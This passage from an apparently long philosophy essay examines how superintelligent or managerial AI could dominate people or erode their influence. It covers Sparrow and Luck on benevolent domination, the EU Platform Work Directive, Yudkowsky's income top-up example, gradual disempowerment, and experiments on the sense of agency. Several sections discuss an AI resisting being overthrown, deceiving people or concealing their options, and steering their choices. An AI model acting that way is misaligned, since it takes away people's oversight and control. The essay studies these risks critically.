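4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in our choices.
5. So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Few people who take superintelligence seriously doubt that it could interfere in people's lives. The harder question is again whether it could do so "arbitrarily", and Sparrow considers three reasons for thinking that friendliness would remove the problem.

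Sparrow argues that an AI that interfered only in people's interests would still be a dictator, though a benevolent one. Its power would be compatible with people's freedom only if they could resist it. Pettit similarly says of paternalism that if I act on my own view of what is good for you and discount yours, I dominate you, even if I mean well.

Or the AI might ask people what they want and then carry it out, like a civil service. Sparrow sees some merit in this, since AI can be a useful tool. But he thinks consultation isn't enough, because power must be "hostage to reason". The powerful must justify what they do in terms that people accept, and people must be able to stop them if the justification fails. Citizens can overthrow a government as a last resort, but a superintelligence could presumably defeat any such attempt, so it would consult people only for as long as it chose to.

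The most ambitious proposal is to build an AI that never turns on people. Sparrow distinguishes an AI that never *will* want to harm anyone from one that *cannot* want to. People would still depend on what the first kind happens to want. The second might leave them free, but he doubts that a machine with such fixed limits would be a genuine agent, or that anyone could impose them on a superintelligence. Fixing its motives would also be dangerous if its idea of human interests differed from people's own. He admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. It is the weakest part of his argument, because if an AI were certain never to want to harm anyone, it is hard to say what people would lose merely because it could.

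Sparrow also applies Pettit's "eyeball test", which holds that free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery, even when one is much richer. He argues that people could not meet a superintelligence on those terms and would have every reason to pander to it, as dogs work to please whoever feeds them. The test seems unreliable for AI if it measures how people feel. The part-timer who called Luna a near non-entity would pass it, and so might someone whose AI was far more powerful and had learned to be good company. Pettit's test assumes that people usually judge their relationships accurately, and a charming machine could make that false. Sparrow's better point is that people would not be the AI's equals, whatever they felt.

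He concludes that anyone who sees a real risk of superintelligence has a strong reason to stop the research that might produce it. He allows that people should perhaps agree to become pets in some circumstances, but the benefits would have to be spectacular.

### Would a good God dominate us?

Luck applies the same argument to God. Suppose a being is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good. It could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could stop it. It might consult people before flooding the world, but they could not depose it if they disliked its decision, and they could not look it in the eye as an equal. So if Sparrow's premises are true, we should not want a good God to exist.

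Many people, including some who don't believe in God, would be glad if God existed. Luck calls them pro-theists, and they have to reject at least one premise. Others will accept the conclusion. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in 1997 that he hoped there was no God, and the parallel gives readers who share his hope no reason to disagree with Sparrow.

Luck suggests that pro-theists reject the unqualified premise that we should want to be free, and compares two futures to show why. In both, a friendly superintelligence helps humanity transform itself, but humanity slowly becomes decadent and fearful and decides to attack every alien civilization that might one day threaten its comforts. In one future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humans destroy or dominate all sentient life. In the other, the AI can act against human interests, and it stops them. The second future is better,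 although the AI dominates humanity in it. Luck concludes that we should want to be optimally free, meaning as free as possible while leaving room for a dominator that would interfere only when interfering was right.

Parenting is a more ordinary example. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that raising children without any domination would deprive them of the care and intimacy they need, so parents should have power over them, but no more than necessary. Luck uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes permissible, and does not think adults are like children in this respect. Even a rightful dominator would have to weigh the downsides of stepping in. Stopping a parent from scolding a child a little too harshly is probably not worth it, while stopping one who burns a child with a cigarette clearly is.

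The parallel shows that freedom from domination can't outweigh everything else, but Sparrow more or less grants this when he allows that people might agree to be pets if they got enough in return. His argument, as he wrote it, requires only that freedom be a strong reason, so he and Luck disagree less than the numbered premises make it seem.

The parallel is less convincing as a guide to building an AI. Luck borrows a conception of God from the philosopher Richard Swinburne, on which perfect goodness follows from knowing what is best and being free of irrational influences. Such a being couldn't want to do wrong, but an AI's friendliness would depend on engineers, who could get it wrong or change it later. Luck does use the comparison well to answer one of Sparrow's doubts, arguing that if God can be an agent without being able to have immoral desires, an AI with fixed good motives could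 be one too. The comparison doesn't resolve the more serious doubt about whether anyone could build such an AI.

Luck argues that it would be suspect to wish that there were no benevolent, advanced aliens. That seems true, but it doesn't address whether to build a benevolent, more powerful being. Unlike the existence of God, the creation of such an AI is a human decision. A person might be delighted to learn that a benevolent power watches over her and still object to a company creating one and placing her under it without asking.

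The two futures concern harm to others. Most people accept that somebody should have the power to stop a massacre. It doesn't follow that anybody should have the power to improve an adult's life against her will, and in the challenge case the AI's only reason for acting is to improve her life. Luck is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of dominator.

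People would find it hard to tell when a more powerful AI's decisions were arbitrary, and they would need to know this to contest them. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) points out that theories of legitimate power assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Rost applies six tests to a hypothetical superintelligence with limited governing powers and finds structural failures on four. Better institutions might repair two of these, but Rost thinks the other two would need new theory. Non-domination is one of those two, because a permanent gap in ability undermines the checks that people would use to enforce any rule.

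### Who has power over the clerk

The gap between the clerk in the shop case and her AI manager is much smaller, and a firm is behind the AI. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whose argument Hamilton reports, say that algorithms can't dominate anyone because they have no will of their own, but that they may still transmit the will of the people who made them. If a bank uses an algorithm to decide on loans, customers need some power over the bank.

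At Andon Market, this points to the firm. Andon Labs employs the staff, can overrule Luna or switch it off, and steered Luna toward the dismissal before carrying it out. Luna's power over shifts and tasks is delegated, but it has real discretion in using that power. For weeks it excused an employee's lateness without its owners having asked it to, so it was doing more than carrying out their wishes. Luna is most like a foreman with an absent employer. The worker is subject to the foreman's decisions from day to day, and to the employer's whenever the employer takes an interest. Whether Luna has a will in some deeper sense makes little difference to the worker, who lacks control over its decisions either way.

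The firm's oversight doesn't solve the problem, because it gives control of Luna to Andon Labs, not to the clerk. If Andon Labs can reverse any of Luna's orders and the clerk has no control over Andon Labs, she is only subject to the firm's power instead of Luna's.

The right to quit gives a clerk some power over her employer, depending on how much she would lose by leaving. If she could quickly find work at another shop, she has little to fear from this one. Platform drivers often have more to lose. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes Human Rights Watch research across a dozen countries in which drivers said they accepted unsafe rides because refusing might lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. Nobody had to order them to accept, and they were formally free to refuse, much as a slave is free to annoy a master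 who can punish him.

Quitting also doesn't change a bad decision. For that, a worker needs to be able to contest it before someone who can reverse it.

### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually known as the Platform Work Directive, is an attempt to create that right for people who work through apps. It applies to companies that organize paid work at a customer's request and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. The company can be based anywhere, as long as the work is done in the EU. RentAHuman might well be covered when it finds someone a job in Lisbon. A gift shop with an AI manager probably would not be, because its customers are buying gifts, not labour.

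Under the directive, a person must be presumed to be an employee if the facts suggest that a platform directs and controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. The directive's rules on algorithms also protect self-employed people, with some exceptions.

By a worker's first day, the platform must tell her in plain language which kinds of decision its software makes or supports, what the main factors are and how much each one counts. She can later ask for an explanation of any such decision and discuss it with a contact person. For serious decisions, such as closing her account or refusing to pay her, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. She can ask for a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or, if it can't, compensate her. Only a human may decide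 to restrict, suspend or close an account. The staff who oversee the software must have the authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so.

These rules come fairly close to what Sparrow means by "hostage to reason". The platform has to justify its decisions in the explanation, but the review is a weaker check than it looks because the platform conducts it. The outside check comes from other articles, which require that workers have access to impartial dispute resolution and let courts order a platform to hand over evidence. A platform may not retaliate against someone who complains. Workers can also take their ratings to a competitor, which makes it easier to quit.

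Software may still assign the jobs and set the pay. A courier can ask why the app sent her across the city, but by then she has usually made the trip. The firing at Andon Market would probably have complied with the rule requiring a human decision, had the rule applied there, even though the people who approved the firing had also done most to bring it about. The rule protects workers from software errors but not from the software's owner, and a hurried official may approve whatever the software proposes. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) criticizes the EU's data protection law and its AI Act for neglecting the quality of human oversight. The directive's protection for staff who overrule the software should help a little, but a law can't easily make people pay attention.

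Workers' ability to contest these decisions matters because platforms get many of them wrong. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. Europeans have won some cases without the directive. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against Deliveroo because its system cut riders' access to shifts if they had missed work, even when they were ill or on strike. Simet and Bacciarelli report that in August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for firing drivers through automated systems.

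A directive instructs governments to pass laws, and until they do, a courier generally can't rely on it against a private company. Only four EU countries met this directive's deadline of 2 December 2026, according to Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (2026), published by the news site EUobserver. The four were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026), a Hungarian summary, which adds that about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive.

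Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft by the start of December. Germany's Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, had asked the federal government for a bill in a September resolution (Eurofound, 2026). Some of the latecomers already protect platform workers in other ways. Spain introduced its own presumption of employment in 2021 and Belgium did so in 2023, according to Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive*.

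A country can meet the directive's deadline without passing a generous law. While Estonia was preparing its law, the minister responsible said in ERR News' *How will the incoming platform work law affect workers' security?* that the country would do the minimum, though platforms would have to justify blocking an account. Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute, quoted in Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), sees a serious risk that Czechia will use the directive as a Trojan horse to weaken protections in other kinds of work. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) suggests that some governments may be waiting in the hope that the EU will weaken the directive. The European Commission can take countries that miss the deadline to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine them.

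The AI Act will require employers to tell people when they are subject to certain high-risk systems, but according to Digital Policy Alert, that right begins to apply on 2 December 2027. Until then, a European clerk with an AI manager would have to look to other laws.

### When there is nobody to appeal to

Laws like these depend on somebody stronger than the platform to enforce them. Uber, for example, has to take the Dutch regulator seriously. The mathematician in the research case can rely on the same kind of protection if a funder uses the AI to set her problems and will stop paying her for refusing them. She could appeal against losing her grant or look for another funder.

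She would find it harder to contest the choice of problem. If she asks why the AI gave her this lemma and not the one she proposed, it may offer an explanation that she can't assess. This is Rost's difficulty on a small scale. She could still judge the AI by how well the problems it chose over several years had turned out.

She may also wonder who controls the AI. Matthieu Queloz worried that a third party more powerful than the user could manipulate her through a personalized AI adviser. Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, replies that the proposed design should rule out such interference if developers honour it, but a republican would want to know what happens to developers who don't.

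The AI could also solve her lemma overnight. If it did so because somebody needed the answer, it would not have dominated her. Pettit counts only more or less deliberate attempts to worsen a person's choices, so a commuter who unknowingly takes someone's favourite seat has not dominated her either. But suppose that the AI holds back so that she can have her three weeks. She then has the problem only for as long as it chooses to leave it to her, and Sparrow would say that this is how a pet has the run of the house. The comparison seems too harsh if this is one lemma among many things in her life. It would be fairer if every problem she could work on were hers on the same terms. (Whether mathematicians as a group would still influence their subject is a separate question.)

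In the open version of the challenge case, the sailor can turn back whenever he likes. If the AI only designed the voyage, it has no more power over him than the author of a guidebook. If it also supplies his food, his house and the boat, he remains in its power even after he quits the voyage. The clerk can leave her manager because there are other employers, but if one superintelligence ran everything, the sailor would have nowhere else to go, and no court could make it answer him.

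In the secret version, the AI has already interfered. Pettit wants there to be "no doorkeeper who can close a door—or jam it, or conceal it" with little difficulty or penalty, and this AI has concealed the option of a year spent knowing the truth about the medicine. The sailor can't contest a deception he doesn't know about. Luck's defence of rightful interference does little to justify the deception, since the sailor was not about to hurt anybody. If he had asked the AI beforehand to surprise him now and then, and could call the arrangement off, he would have some control over the deception, just as the alcoholic who asked his friend to lock up the drink has some control over the friend's interference.

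## Whether a person's choices still change the outcome

An AI that never overruled anyone could still arrange things so that people's choices made no difference to the outcome. The usual test of real influence is counterfactual dependence, which means that the outcome would have been different if the person had chosen differently.

Influence is always over a particular outcome. A train passenger's choice of seat affects her view but not her arrival time. A person can also cause an outcome without having influence over it. If a firefighter puts out a house fire while another crew stands ready, she saves the house, but the other crew would have saved it without her.

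### A gift, a top-up and a lump sum

In *Free to Optimize* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, imagines an AI that forecasts a person will earn $999,750 if left alone. To bring her total to at least $1 million, it gives her $250, and she earns the rest. She appears to have done nearly everything herself, since the AI supplied only 0.025% of the money. But if the AI would have made up any shortfall, however large, it would have given her the whole million had she done nothing.

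So the same $250 could come from very different policies. Here is what she would end up with under three of them:

| She earns | Fixed gift of $250 | Top-up to $1,000,000 | Lump sum of $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $250 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $500,250 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

Under the top-up, her total is the same in every row, so it doesn't depend on her work. The lump sum is 4,000 times as large as the fixed gift, yet it doesn't reduce her influence, because every dollar she earns still adds a dollar to the total. Yudkowsky accepts the odd-looking result that an AI can give someone much more and interfere with her life less.

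A guaranteed minimum takes away a person's influence over an outcome only to the extent that what she could achieve lies below that minimum. If an AI topped up people's incomes to $1 million, someone who could earn $3 million would still have influence over her total, because the AI would stop paying once she had earned the first million. A top-up to $20,000 would protect people from destitution and leave most of them in control of most of their income.

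Even with the $1 million top-up, she still decides how to spend the year, although she can't affect her bank balance. As one reader commented under the essay, she can work and become rich, or do nothing and have a fortune and a life of idleness.

### If the AI pays in advance

If the AI waited until December and made up the difference, her work would clearly have no effect on the total. But in Yudkowsky's example, the AI pays in advance, based on a forecast. He presents a debate between two views of this case, which disagree about what to hold fixed when imagining that she had slacked off.

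One view treats what the AI has already done as fixed. The AI has handed over $250 and left, and she would have only that if she did nothing, so the other $999,750 depends on what she does. The opposing view treats the AI's policy as fixed. If she were going to do nothing, the AI would have foreseen it and given her $1 million, so her total never depended on what she did.

The same disagreement arises in Newcomb's Problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A very reliable predictor offers someone an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box. It has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted she would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted she would take both. Some people argue that the contents are already fixed, so taking both boxes must leave her $1,000 better off. Others point out that people who take only the closed box end up rich. Yudkowsky sides with the second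 group, and in the essay he sympathizes with the view that counts the AI's policy.

Much of the question about influence doesn't depend on solving Newcomb's Problem, which philosophers have argued about for more than fifty years. An AI has to base its forecast on evidence such as a person's habits and record. If she decides at twenty to take life easy, the forecast at thirty will reflect that and the AI will pay her more, by ordinary cause and effect. So even someone who counts only the AI's acts should agree that her general attitude to work has no effect on her yearly total. The two views disagree only about what she does after each forecast.

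The accuracy of the forecast matters when the AI pays in advance. Suppose it expects a person to earn *f* and pays her 1,000,000 − *f*. If she actually earns *e*, her total is 1,000,000 + (*e* − *f*), so she ends up above or below $1 million by the amount the forecast was wrong. That amount could be large if the AI is as fallible as a human accountant, but it would be close to zero if the AI's forecasts were nearly perfect. People would then be left to argue about whether she could have earned an amount the AI didn't predict.

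Yudkowsky admits that counting the policy has an alarming consequence. A person might be happy with a gift of $250 if that was all the AI could afford, and object to the same gift if the AI had chosen the figure to hit a target. It is hard for an AI to help people who care about the reasoning behind its help as well as the result. He replies that people do sometimes care how a result comes about. Nobody minds who cures cancer, but many people would mind whether they had earned their own living. (Whether influence matters for its own sake is a further question.)

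A reader suggested a less alarming version, which is that she cares what the AI would have done if she had worked more or less. Another added that the outcome should change in proportion to the change in her actions. This seems better than Yudkowsky's version because people could apply it by looking at how the AI treats those who slack off, without inspecting its reasoning.

### Help that people can plan around

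Yudkowsky sees two dangers in strong help. It can cut the link between a person's choices and the result she wants, as the top-up does. It can also make her so confident of rescue that she stops trying, even if trying would have worked. He mentions the children of very rich parents, some of whom do little with their lives because they can rely on a trust fund. The lump sum avoids the first danger, because every dollar she earns still adds to what she has, but it may make the second worse, because she may not bother to earn anything with $1 million in the bank.

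An AI might try to keep people motivated by hiding that it is ready to help. Yudkowsky remarks that this didn't work well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, who ran the US central bank. A superintelligence could probably deceive people more successfully, but he also objects in principle. People want to steer their own lives, not merely believe that they do.

He proposes instead that an AI could improve the rules by which the world works and then leave people alone. He got the idea from learning why courts follow precedent. He had thought they did so out of blind respect for the past, but precedent lets people sign contracts and make plans because they can predict how a court will rule. Gravity is also predictable, so people studied it and learned to fly instead of praying for exceptions. If an AI might step in for anyone at any time, people would have more reason to plead with it than to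 learn how anything works.

A reader doubted that rules good enough to improve the world much would be simple enough for people to use. Another replied that people need to understand the rules, even if they can't understand the process that produced them. Yudkowsky concedes that modern law does badly by this standard, since no one can know all the regulations. Andon Market's rulebook was far shorter but also did badly, since an employee could hardly have planned around a lateness rule that Luna forgot for weeks.

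Besides being stable and simple, the rules have to let different efforts lead to different results. A rule that tops up everyone's income to $1 million is stable and simple, but it would remove nearly everyone's influence over their income.

### Prediction and steering

*Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that being predicted or assisted does not in itself take away a person's agency. The laws of physics already govern everything she does, and she still makes her own decisions. On this view, a superintelligence that foresees her decisions, or carries them out for her, reduces her agency no more than physics does. She loses it only if something interferes with her mind, for example by rewriting her brain.

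The post proposes a way to tell which decisions are a person's own. It considers every life she might lead, under every possible influence, and excludes those in which something has turned her into a different person or overpowered her judgment. Her decisions in the remaining lives, taken together, show what she would legitimately decide. An AI could work this out only by consulting how she would choose. It couldn't choose for her, because the choice would then be the AI's. So no machine, however capable, can take over the job of making her choices.

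Yudkowsky would agree about prediction. In his essay, the view that counts the AI's policy also doesn't treat physics as a threat, because a person is part of physics. The top-up is a problem because the AI, unlike gravity, picks an outcome and adjusts its own actions until it gets it. The LessWrong post is also mainly about whether a decision is a person's own, while influence concerns what follows from the decision. The woman with the top-up may have freely decided to work all year, but she would have had $1 million whether or not she worked.

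Readers of *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do*, apparently an earlier version of the post, raised the harder problem that an AI that knows how a person reacts can choose what she encounters. One reader imagined an AI finding someone a spouse by making a self-driving car bump into theirs when both people were single and in the right mood to meet. The reader counted this as help, like seating two friends together at a dinner party. But if an AI could do the same with every decision, and never failed, people's choices would reliably serve the AI's goals. The author replied that someone so heavily manipulated is no longer really there to decide. That may be right about extreme cases, but it leaves open how much steering is too much.

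Suppose an AI arranges for two people to meet, and they marry. The marriage was counterfactually dependent on them if the AI would have let the matter drop had they disliked each other, but not if it would have kept arranging meetings until they married.

### When institutions stop needing people

Ordinary people influence their society mostly by acting together, since one worker who stays at home barely affects a country's output and one vote almost never decides an election. If every worker stayed at home, the economy would stop, so employers and governments have to consider what workers want even when nobody is on strike.

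In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues argue that people could lose this influence without any AI trying to seize power. The process would go roughly like this:

1. Firms replace workers with AI because it does the work better or more cheaply, so people lose their wages and their part in economic decisions.
2. Governments that no longer depend on their citizens' labour have less reason to represent them.
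3. AI systems produce more and more of the culture, which can exploit people's weaknesses and make it harder for them to organize.
4. Each loss makes the others harder to reverse, since people with less money and less political power are worse placed to defend what they have left.

There would probably be an intermediate stage. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against autonomous agents. Workers who could use AI well might even gain influence for a while.

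People might also keep their formal rights throughout, even as their votes stop affecting policy. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes an end state in which people still vote and hold office, but automated processes make the decisions that matter. Each time an institution bypasses human judgment to save money, it becomes less able to use that judgment later, until nobody has the expertise or standing to contest the AI's decisions.

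People can let an AI make decisions and still have influence over them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people often delegate while keeping the power to change the goals and the rules. It counts humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. A town that lets an AI run its buses still has influence over them if the council can take back control and someone still knows how to draw up a timetable.

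*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, another LessWrong post, doubts that this process would disempower everyone. If AI systems did what their owners wanted, wages would disappear, but the income would go to the human owners of capital. The few dozen people in charge of the leading governments and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were losing control, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. The post therefore expects extreme concentration of power in human hands. It guesses that properly aligned AI is ten times less likely to disempower all humans than either this concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI is to occur. It describes one version of the process as more convincing than expected, in which people compete by using slightly misaligned AI and gradually persuade themselves that what it does is fine.

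One of the paper's authors answered a similar objection in *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, saying that even if everyone had a perfectly loyal AI representative, they might be unable to solve collective action problems. In these problems, each party does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. If several local governments in an arms race each had an AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate an end to it, or they might invent cleverer ways to commit to threats. The author is unsure, and thinks the dispute depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter. Duvenaud made a similar point about competition in an interview with Rob Wiblin.

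This is a good objection to the claim that every human would lose power, but a clerk who owns no shares would lose her influence whether power passed to forty people or to no human. The post notes that governments could tax the income of AI systems and give it to people. That might make her rich, but she could rely on the money only if her vote still affected the government. Otherwise, whoever controlled the money could take it away, and republican theorists object to such dependence even on a kind master.

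Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the account by Kulveit and colleagues includes only feedback that makes matters worse, as though societies would slide toward disaster without anyone noticing and fighting back. The objection also applies to the clerk. Jedlička expects people to organize, countries to take different paths, and the mere expectation of powerful AI to cause upheaval, much as a rumour can ruin a sound bank. He borrows an image from Roland's *War and Technology* (2016) of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it.

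Resistance seems likely, but people have often resisted by withholding something the powerful needed, such as labour, taxes or military service. A strike by shop clerks is a serious threat only while shops need clerks. People will probably understand a gradual problem better later, but they may also have less power to do anything about it, which counts against a suggestion in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that better understanding later is a reason to wait.

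### How small nudges add up

Before Kulveit's paper, *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argued that people could lose power to AI systems that don't seek it, even if those systems were truthful and tried to do what people intended. Because people's intentions change, an AI can make them simpler and therefore easier to satisfy.

In simulations, researchers had an artificial "person" choose repeatedly among four options with the same average value. When each option's value drifted at random, the person was still choosing all four at similar rates after 10,000 choices. The researchers then added an AI that recommended the option it predicted would be most valuable and slightly raised that option's value each time. Each increase was only 1/200 the size of the random changes, but the person ended up choosing one option almost exclusively.

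A rough calculation shows why such a small nudge can matter. Random pushes mostly cancel out, so 10,000 of them typically move a value about as far as 100 (the square root of 10,000) pushes in the same direction. If the AI gives 10,000 nudges, each 1/200 the size of a random push, they add up to 50 pushes if they all go the same way. Over the whole run, the AI's influence is therefore comparable to that of chance, and it keeps favouring an option that is already ahead.

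Giving the AI a fixed picture of the person's original values reduced the loss of options but didn't prevent it. A hard limit on how far the AI could shift any value preserved the person's options, a result the researchers call trivial. They want designers to score each of an AI's actions on how it affects people's future options, separately from the reward it brings. An action that took options away from anyone would be given a penalty, which could be set so high that no benefit outweighed it.

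The simulations show what happens if recommending an option makes it more valuable to people, but not how often real recommendations have this effect. The simulated person also collected more reward with the AI than without it, so she was worse off only if having options matters apart from the reward they bring. A reader of Mitelut's summary argued that people do value having options, and that an AI which had really learned human values would therefore leave them several good ones. Mitelut replied that human values are flexible and that biology sets no firm limit on how far they can be weakened, in which case an AI could also weaken people's desire for options.

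### The clerk, the mathematician and the sailor

The clerk in the shop case has plenty of influence over the delivery. If she doesn't unpack the boxes, they stay packed until someone else comes in. Step-by-step instructions reduce her say over how she does the work, but not over whether it gets done. She has much less influence over whether the shop survives, as the part-timer at Andon Market found when he worried about its losses. Her influence over the delivery gives her some bargaining power because the AI needs a person to do the physical work, but she would lose both if good robots could do it instead.

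The mathematician's influence depends on what the AI would do if she gave up. If it would prove the lemma itself, her work affects only who proves it, how and when. If it would never try to prove it, whether a proof exists may depend on her, but only because the AI is withholding a proof that other people could use.

An AI that keeps adjusting the difficulty of a mathematician's problems also has an effect similar to topping up her income. Suppose it always picks lemmas that will take her about three weeks. If she improves, the lemmas get harder, and she proves as many a year as before. Her efforts still affect how hard a problem she can solve, but counting her results wouldn't show this. Mathematicians as a group could still influence their subject if the AI chose problems partly in response to what they found interesting, but they would find it harder to insist on this once nobody needed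 their proofs.

In either version of the challenge case, the sailor's voyage makes no difference to the clinic's supplies. He may still have a great deal of influence over the boat, his own skill and whether he reaches the island, depending on how the AI responds when he does badly. If it would quietly repair a bad joint in the hull, correct his course at night and send a tow whenever he fell behind, he would arrive however badly he sailed. If it would rescue him from drowning but otherwise let him fail, he would lose only his influence over whether he died at sea. Reaching the island would still depend on him and the weather.

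## The feeling of being in control

If an AI quietly corrected a sailor's course every night, he would probably still feel that he was steering. Psychologists measure this sense of agency either by asking people about it or by having them estimate the time between their own action and its effect.

### Questions and clocks

A simple way to measure the feeling of control is to ask people, after a task, to rate how much control they had or how far they caused the result. Their answers depend on the wording. *The obedient mind and the volitional brain* gives the example of someone riding an unfamiliar bicycle, who knows she is causing the wobbling but feels little control over it. People may also misremember, or give the answer they think the researcher wants.

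In 2002 Patrick Haggard, Sam Clark and Jeri Kalogeras at University College London found what looked like a way around these problems. NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019) describes their experiment, in which people pressed a button and then heard a tone. When people pressed it voluntarily, the press and the tone seemed closer together in time than they were. This did not happen when something else moved their finger. Many researchers have since used this effect, known as intentional binding, to measure the sense of agency. It appeals to them because people only have to judge a length of time, so they can't easily shape their answers to look more or less in control.

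It is unclear whether intentional binding has much to do with intentions. Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues tested this in virtual reality in *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (2019). Sometimes people pressed a virtual button by moving their own hand, and sometimes they kept still and watched the virtual hand press it while a device on their finger supplied the sensation of touch. The gap between the press and the tone that followed seemed equally short in both conditions, and longer only when the button went down by itself. People still reported a stronger sense of agency when they had moved their own hand.

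In *Intentional Binding*, Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023) had everyone press a key and then see a shape change colour, and varied only whether the key press seemed to cause the change. In one condition, the shape had been changing colour all along, so the last change looked as if it would have happened anyway. People felt responsible for the change only in the other condition, but their estimates of the time between the key press and the change were the same in both. Gutzeit and colleagues suggest that people may simply perceive less time between any events that seem to belong together.

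Some studies support temporal binding as a measure of the feeling of control, because they found that it rises and falls with people's own ratings, but other studies have found no relation. *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* compared the two in patients and in healthy people and found no relation. Until someone explains why the results differ, the ratings seem the safer evidence about how people feel.

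### Four levels of autopilot

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used both measures to study what happens to the sense of agency as a machine takes over more of a job. Thirteen people with no particular flying expertise supervised a simulated aircraft. Whenever another aircraft appeared in its path, someone or something had to choose a new heading, dial it in and press a button to carry it out. The experiment handed these steps to the computer one at a time:

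| Level of automation | Chooses the heading | Dials it in | Presses the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Person | Person | Person |
| Low | Computer | Person | Person |
| High | Computer | Computer | Person |
| Full | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Each person did nine trials at each level of automation. After every trial they estimated the delay between the command and a message about whether it had worked. The actual delay was 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds. After each set of nine they rated, from 0 to 3, how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. The ratings fell and the estimated delays grew with every step up in automation, except that estimates of the shortest delay showed no clear effect.

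The two measures had an average correlation of −0.84 within each person. This is weaker evidence of a link than its size suggests, because each person supplied only four pairs of numbers, and any two measures that change steadily with automation will correlate strongly. Busyness could also explain the time estimates, since people who have just chosen a heading and dialled it in have been busier, and being busy can itself make time seem shorter.

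People's ratings showed that they felt less like the cause of the manoeuvre at the high level of automation, where they only pressed the button to start it, than when they had also dialled in the heading. They felt most like its cause when they had chosen the heading themselves. A clerk who carries out one prompt after another is roughly at the low level, where the computer decides and the person does the work. She might therefore feel less responsible for a tidy shop than a clerk who had decided where to start, even if she moved just as many boxes.

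Orders from people seem to have a similar effect. The review *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* reports that people had a weaker sense of agency when they followed coercive instructions than when they chose freely. The people giving the orders also had a weaker sense of agency than when they acted themselves. In another experiment the review describes, people had a stronger sense of agency when they had more alternatives. Some research of this kind relies on binding, so it is weaker evidence than the autopilot ratings.

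### Langer's lottery tickets

The people in the simulator felt less in control when they had less influence on the result. *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) discusses the best-known evidence that people can also feel in control of outcomes that depend only on chance.

In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer reported an experiment in which office workers bought $1 lottery tickets. Twenty-seven people chose their own ticket, and the experimenter picked one for each of the other 26. Before the draw, they could name a price for selling their ticket back. The people who had chosen their ticket asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning.

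In another of Langer's experiments, people learned their three lottery numbers either over several days or all at once. They could then swap their ticket for one in a lottery with obviously better odds. Of those who learned their numbers over several days, 64% kept the worse ticket, compared with 32% of the others. Langer concluded that choosing, or just being more involved, gave people an illusion of control.

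The finding about choice made it into textbooks, and Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion*, expected to replicate it. They ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people and mostly didn't find it. They also noted that Langer's office workers might have asked for more money for the cards they chose without thinking they were more likely to win. Someone who picked a favourite player might just like the card, or dread selling it and then seeing it win.

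In one of the new experiments, people received 50 cents and could bet some of it on a number. When all the numbers had the same chance of winning, those who chose a number and those who were given one both bet 18 cents on average. When some numbers were more likely to win than others, those who chose bet 25 cents and those given one bet 20. So people responded to having a choice when it improved their chances.

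A small effect appeared when people estimated the chance that each of several identical boxes held the single prize. With three boxes, people who had chosen theirs gave it a 35.6% chance on average, compared with 32.1% among people who had been assigned one. Klusowski and colleagues had an explanation for this too. Suppose a few people believe that prizes tend to be in the middle box. If they can choose, they will take that box and rate its chances highly. If the computer assigns them a box, it will usually be a different one. The choosers will look overconfident as a group even though choosing didn't change anyone's beliefs.

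In *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*, Monson, James and colleagues (2024) repeated the three-box experiment with 3,064 people. About 21% gave the boxes unequal chances before anyone had selected a box, and about 22% did so afterwards, whether or not they had chosen their own box. People who believed in things like horoscopes were more likely to give unequal chances.

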